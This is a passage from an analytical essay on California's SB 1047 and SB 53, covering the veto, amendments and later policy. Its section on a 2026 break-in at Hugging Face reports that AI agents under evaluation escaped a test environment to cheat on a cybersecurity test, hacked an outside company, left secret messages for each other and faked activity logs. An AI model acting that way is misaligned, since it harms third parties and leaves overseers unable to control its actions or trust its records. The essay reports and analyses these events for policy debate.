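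Wiener replied, in the Carnegie Endowment's summary, that the bill would encourage developers to deal with risks early without burdening the open community that built on their work. Brookings added that the bill made a difference only where negligence law did not already impose the same duty. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig went further, arguing that safer open models would attract more developers. But the bill would have given the Attorney General a clear route to sue and set out what a careful developer should have done. It would also have made publishing the weights of the largest models legally riskier, and no amendment changed that. Whether this was a fault depends on how dangerous those models were likely to become.

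### Perjury and proof of safety

Early versions of the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator told founders that they could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". That was false, because perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, and an honest mistake about a model's risks doesn't qualify.

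a16z's lawyers made a better argument in August. Executives would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms that nobody could measure. Fear of prosecution would lead them to list every conceivable danger, and the certificates would become useless. The firm cited research on financial disclosure, which found that analysts' decisions get worse once companies disclose too much. Wiener removed the perjury penalty on 15 August and left liars to the state's existing civil penalties. Since California rarely prosecutes anyone for perjury, Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference. It did leave opponents with no prison sentence to warn founders about.

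Opponents also claimed that the bill required developers to prove their models safe. Midha said developers must show that a model "can't possibly" have a hazardous use. Researchers at the University of California and at Caltech wrote open letters against the bill, and the Caltech group called the required confidence "virtually impossible". An early draft of the bill was stricter, requiring a developer seeking an exemption to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. But by the time of the Caltech letter, the bill required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

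a16z had a sounder complaint, that the bill said what reasonable assurance was not but never said what it was. In August Wiener replaced it with reasonable care, a standard that courts have applied for centuries, and listed factors for judging it. Brookings expected the new wording to be easier for companies to predict but somewhat less demanding. The sponsors paid for legal clarity with some loss of rigour.

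Lofgren doubted that any such standard could work yet. The tests and benchmarks behind it were underdeveloped, she wrote, and the federal guidance the bill cited did not exist. Wiener answered that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had just published a detailed draft, and that companies had already promised in Seoul to run such tests. He warned that a legislature that waited for finished standards would never act. His reply shows that companies could begin testing, but it doesn't answer Lofgren's objection that a developer could pass today's tests without anyone knowing much about whether its model was safe.

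### The new regulator

The original bill would have set up a Frontier Model Division inside California's technology department. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the division's duties would have included reviewing developers' annual certificates. Midha complained that fees and fines on developers would pay for it. In June the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed placing the division under a Board of Frontier Models and letting the division redefine covered models from 2027. a16z thought this made the bill worse, because the division could now decide how many startups to regulate. Anthropic feared that an inexperienced agency would have wide discretion and possibly a political agenda.

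Wiener cut the division from the bill in August but gave the existing Government Operations Agency much of its work, including the powers opponents objected to. That agency took over the computing threshold, the safety guidance and the rules for auditors. The rules for auditors became binding, whereas the division could only have issued advice. The board grew from five members to nine.

### Penalties before harm, and Anthropic's requests

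The July text let the state seek large penalties from a company with an inadequate safety plan, even if nobody had been hurt. Like its opponents, Wiener misdescribed the bill that summer. He told a16z and Y Combinator on 1 July that the Attorney General could sue only if "a catastrophe then occurs". This contradicted his own May letter, which had described the power to stop a dangerous release in advance.

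Anthropic made this the centre of its July letter. It had spent months writing its own safety policy, and had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It argued that in such a new field, officials would probably require the wrong precautions. It wanted the state to make companies publish a plan and tell the truth about it, but let them decide what it contained. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic promised its support only if the legislature made all the changes listed in the letter.

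The August amendments granted a good many of them:

- the quality of a company's plan became a factor in judging reasonable care;
- the Frontier Model Division, the perjury penalty and a rule on uniform pricing for computing disappeared;
- developers had to record specific tests before releasing a model and no longer before training it;
- civil penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat.

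Anthropic did not get every change it wanted. It had asked for 15 days to report a safety incident, but the bill kept the 72-hour deadline. Cloud companies still had to identify their largest customers, and the whistleblower rules stayed broad, although contractors' duties became lighter. The definition of critical harm kept its catch-all for other grave harms, which Anthropic had called vague. The Attorney General could also still seek an injunction before any harm occurred, so Brookings overstated the amendment's effect when it wrote that the state could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened.

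On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway" between the original and the company's own proposal. Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden. It saw most value in the duty to publish safety plans and be honest about them, since without the bill nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests.

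Anthropic's verdict was the most useful from industry, because the company would have had to obey the law and had said exactly what it disliked. Amodei also mildly rebuked the sponsors, writing that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters "underrated" the harm done by unnecessary rules "until very late in the process".

### Objections that no amendment could meet

Many opponents thought the bill regulated the wrong thing. Andrew Ng told Fortune (2024) in July that there were "sensible proposals" for regulating AI but that SB 1047 was not among them. He and LeCun wanted governments to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself. Ng favoured measures such as banning deepfake pornography and labelling AI-generated material. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but dismissed them because the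 bill still regulated "model development instead of misuse".

Li and Lofgren added that the bill ignored harms people already suffered, such as discrimination and deepfakes, in favour of hypothetical ones. Wiener replied, convincingly, that California passes its laws one subject at a time, and he listed nine other bills then before the legislature that dealt with those harms.

The dispute over misuse is harder to settle. a16z pointed out that building a biological weapon is already a crime. But the threat of prison may not deter someone planning mass murder, and a prosecution comes too late for the victims. Lofgren and Eshoo suggested controlling the physical equipment needed to build such weapons. That could work for weapons but would not prevent cyberattacks. The case for regulating developers is strongest for harms that nobody else can prevent in time.

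The other objection was that Washington should make the rules. On 15 August, eight House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Pelosi joined them, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune (2024). The amendments came out too late to be considered in that letter, but Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on 19 August. They welcomed the new public reporting and still opposed the bill. They wrote that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal interference, but thought that in this case the state should defer to Congress, which had to promote innovation as well as prevent harm. They added that America's lead over China in AI was not guaranteed.

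a16z added a constitutional argument. A state may not burden commerce between states out of proportion to the local benefit, and the bill never said that it applied only to companies doing business in California. Wiener insisted that it did, like the state's privacy law, so a company could not escape by moving to Texas. The final definition of a developer still contained no such condition. A court would have had to decide the point.

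In a letter on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued for federal regulation. It said that national security agencies should handle weapons risks, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce experts. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He had a point, since the letter objected to who would enforce the rules. Gandhi, responding to the members of Congress for the co-sponsor Encode Justice in *Setting the Record Straight*, found it surprising that a gridlocked Congress would obstruct a state that was ready to act.

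Wiener had said in May that he would be "very happy" to see a binding federal law, even though it would probably override his own. Anthropic also thought that federal rules might be better in theory but did not expect Congress to act in time. OpenAI's letter named three federal bills that the company supported. As OpenAI described them, one backed the government's AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research computing and the third paid for education. None would have required a developer to test a model before releasing it.

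## The veto, Hendrycks's later views and the evidence since

Newsom accepted much of the sponsors' case when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the argument that California had no role in regulating risks to national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill chose the models it regulated.

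### Newsom's reasons

The bill classified models by the cost and amount of computation used to train them. Newsom thought the law should instead consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. SB 1047 did not consider these factors, so in his view it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He added that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing, and pointed to work by the federal AI Safety Institute and his own agencies.

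He was partly right about basic functions. A company would have had to test a covered model even if it meant to use it only for drafting letters. But the tests concerned only critical harm, and a general-purpose model has no single use that a regulator could classify in advance. The sponsors replied that the bill targeted the models most likely to enable a catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued on his blog, thezvi, that a state can either require developers to build powerful systems safely or tell people what they may do with unsafe ones, and that it cannot enforce the second.

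Newsom's point about smaller models is a weaker argument for a veto, because missing some dangerous models is a reason to extend a bill. SB 1047 did have this gap, since its $100 million floor would have excluded a dangerous model that cost less. Wiener had added the floor to satisfy one group of critics, and Newsom then faulted the bill for being narrow.

Some supporters concluded that political pressure had caused the veto. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that the companies lobbying against the bill "believe they should play by their own rules". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later described the letter in which eight members of Congress opposed the bill and then wrote, "Newsom listened." These are interpretations, and there is evidence on both sides. Fortune reported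 that Newsom wanted Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, to lead the researchers who would propose new guardrails, which supports them. But Newsom's complaint that the bill covered too few models was nearly the opposite of a16z's complaint that it would soon cover too many.

### What Hendrycks has said

The bill's three co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development around the world" in their joint response, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They said they would keep working for AI safety laws. Calvin, rather than Hendrycks, spoke for the Action Fund in Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Hendrycks expressed his disappointment on X, and the bill's supporters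 circulated his post as an example for others to share.

There is little public record of his views on the bill after that. The documentary *SB-1047: The Battle For The Future Of AI* came out in May 2025, but its interviews date from autumn 2024, so they can't show whether anyone later changed their mind. CAIS newsletters give the organisation's views. Hendrycks does not seem to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 that he would have drafted the bill or run the campaign differently.

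His published work did change direction. In March 2025 he released *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which Hendrycks had begun advising a few months earlier. The paper treats advanced AI as a national security problem. Its best-known idea is a form of deterrence in which rival powers would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others through AI. It also proposes keeping advanced chips and the parameters of powerful models away from terrorists and hostile governments, and making the United States less dependent on foreign chip factories.

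No state legislature could do most of what the strategy proposes. Hendrycks may simply have turned to a different part of the problem, or to the people then in power in Washington, so the change of focus doesn't show that the veto persuaded him to give up on California's legislature. The strategy also shares a concern with SB 1047, which would have required developers to protect their models against "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for skilled and well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services. But it contains nothing like the bill's central idea, a state attorney general holding a company to a standard of reasonable care.

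### From the veto to SB 53

In 2025, Newsom's experts produced the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which took a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The proposed solution is to let companies design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence for those practices, and give public bodies the means to check it. Dean Ball, who had attacked SB 1047 in 2024 and has since joined OpenAI, was on the study's advisory group.

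Wiener added the experts' recommendations to his AI bill, SB 53, on 9 July 2025 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Anthropic endorsed the bill, and OpenAI opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year to the day after the veto. The table compares the enrolled SB 1047 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
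|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; the heavier duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Must cover ten listed topics; the developer decides what to promise |
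| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of training cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors, unpaid safety advisers, officers | Employees whose job is to manage safety risks |

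SB 53 kept SB 1047's published safety plan, incident reports and CalCompute proposal. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, although the legislature wrote in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". It added a duty for companies to regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models.

SB 53's maximum penalty is a tenth of what a developer could have paid under SB 1047 for a first violation involving a $100 million model. But the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer just for breaking its own published plan. SB 1047 would have required the Attorney General to show harm or an imminent threat.

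The bill included outside audits until late in the process. A July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly described yearly audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an account of the lobbying, reported that Wiener had removed the audits by September. OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties in a year, and two new political funds had appeared, one set up by Meta and the other backed by a16z and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the bill's weakening to industry lobbying. In December, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that had narrowed who could use the law's whistleblower protections.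 California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, kept the computing threshold that had been central to his objections. Its main duties still do not depend on whether anyone uses a model for high-risk decisions. It replaced SB 1047's minimum training cost with a minimum company income, which excludes small firms even more firmly. The legislature conceded Newsom's other point by acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws. Newsom could fairly argue that a crude size test matters less when it triggers disclosure than when it triggers liability, but he had objected to the test itself.

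### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, an accident tested both texts. Two models that OpenAI was evaluating internally, running as many separate agents, exploited a software flaw to reach the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were apparently trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left one another secret messages, about 700 joined the attack, and some faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself in July, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days.

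No state rule had required OpenAI to report the hack. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident clearly did not apply, because they require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe that has already happened.

The fourth is a closer call than Snow's answer suggests. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Faked logs and secret messages look like deception. The evaluation tested the agents' hacking skill, and OpenAI had presumably not designed it to elicit deception. As for the last condition, the state could reasonably have decided that an attack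 on one company did not demonstrate a greater risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, but it could also have decided that it did.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The enrolled text from the California Legislature mostly supports him. OpenAI's newest models had almost certainly passed both of the bill's thresholds. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack Hugging Face. The definition also included the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", which fits an escape from a sealed test environment fairly well. Other parts of the bill made exceptions for testing, but its reporting rule did not.

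To be reportable, the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because hundreds of agents attacking an outside company posed a greater risk than the same agents confined to a test, whatever they ended up doing. But the break-in was not itself a critical harm, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that it had revealed a danger without adding to one.

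The 72-hour deadline could have mattered a good deal, because the company has acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. However, the bill did not require the Attorney General to publish the report.

The case that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in is much weaker. Its ban on releasing a dangerous model did not apply to "reasonable evaluation", which is what OpenAI was doing. Its cybersecurity rule was mainly about protecting the model from intruders and misuse, but in this case the model itself broke in. The bill did require developers to take reasonable care, from before training began, to keep a model from posing unreasonable risks, and a court might have found that this included securing the test environment. But companies overlook software flaws even when they are legally required to take care.

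The shutdown duty would probably have added little. OpenAI was running the agents on its own systems and could presumably have stopped them, but it didn't decide to do so in time. Calvin, now general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, said that the company seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite red flags. An auditor might have asked about those red flags if the year's audit had come early enough. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. If that had been reported to the state at the time, the state could have asked questions before July.

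Calvin went further, telling Mission Local that if SB 1047 had been in force, California could have begun mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. Both claims are plausible, but nobody can test them. Calvin had campaigned for the bill, and Wiener was running for Congress when he said that events had proved him right and the critics wrong.

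The incident is better evidence on whether to regulate models by size or by use. The models had not been released or deployed in a hospital, a bank or a power station, so a law that applied only to AI deployed in high-risk settings, as Newsom had proposed, would not have covered them. The companies that disclosed break-ins that summer were also among the largest developers, as the sponsors would have predicted, though large developers run the most tests and receive the most scrutiny. Wiener himself now worries about the many open models that anyone can download and that neither of his bills would easily cover.

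### Disclosure, care and the return of audits

SB 53's supporters expected disclosure to give legislators the evidence they needed for later rules. In this case legislators got the evidence because OpenAI chose to release it. The company also let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, but confined them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had a legal right to unredacted documents and a duty to report any breach of the law.

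The public would have learned little even from a reportable incident. People cannot obtain SB 53's incident reports through records requests, and the state may redact what companies call trade secrets before legislators see them (CalMatters, 2025). The first yearly summary is due in 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In response to such criticism, a spokesperson for Newsom said the state had designed the law to be updated as threats changed.

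This record can't show that a duty of care would have worked better, because California has never enacted one specifically for AI developers. A court may soon rule on developers' liability under general law. Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the break-in, and the Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, Wiener's argument that existing law already exposed developers to liability will look stronger, and opponents' fear of SB 1047's liability rules will look somewhat exaggerated.

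On 21 August, soon after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to Constantin (2026). It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development (Fortune, 2026). Its definition of a serious incident closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but would not obviously cover a model that sabotaged its own developer or caused physical damage without touching anyone's data.

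On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four California bills then awaiting Newsom's decision. Two concerned outside checks: SB 813 covered independent risk assessments, and AB 1405 covered standards for auditors. Accounts differ on whether SB 813 requires the assessments. Nair (2026) wrote that it mandates them, while the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* described a framework for them. A framework would create the auditing profession that SB 1047 assumed already existed, but companies could still choose not to hire an auditor.

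Newsom went further on 18 September with an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch", according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reported that the order also told the Government Operations Agency to speed up recently enacted laws on AI oversight. SB 1047 would have given much of its rule-making to the same agency.

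The order is still much weaker than the bill. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that it does not yet require a shutoff and only asks experts to consider one alongside independent audits. Newsom's office named the experts five days later in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). The bill he vetoed two years earlier would have made shutdown and audits mandatory, in wording that legislators and companies had argued over for seven months. Newsom can say, consistently with his veto message, that he was waiting for evidence and now has it, but his critics can reply that the evidence was an attack on another company.

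### State or federal rules

Many opponents of SB 1047 had asked California to leave AI regulation to Congress, but in September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still preferred federal regulation and called for an AI Safety Institute with power over reinforcement learning, the reward-based training method he blamed for the OpenAI incident. Most other signers of the 2024 letter declined to comment or did not reply.

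OpenAI's position has shifted more. It now supports state bills while asking Congress for mandatory national rules, which is close to Wiener's position in 2024.

Opponents had also feared that other states would copy California or pass conflicting laws. SB 53 has since inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi's study, though companies may find three similar laws easier to follow than three different ones. To avoid duplication, SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. That was a sensible answer to the objection, though it does little until such a rule exists.

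The long wait for Congress supports the sponsors' view that a state had to act if anyone was going to. But it does not show that state rules work, since the rule California chose did not lead to a report of the most serious AI incident the state had seen. At a hearing in late October 2026, California legislators questioned AI executives and experts and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). They can introduce new bills once the next session opens on 7 December.
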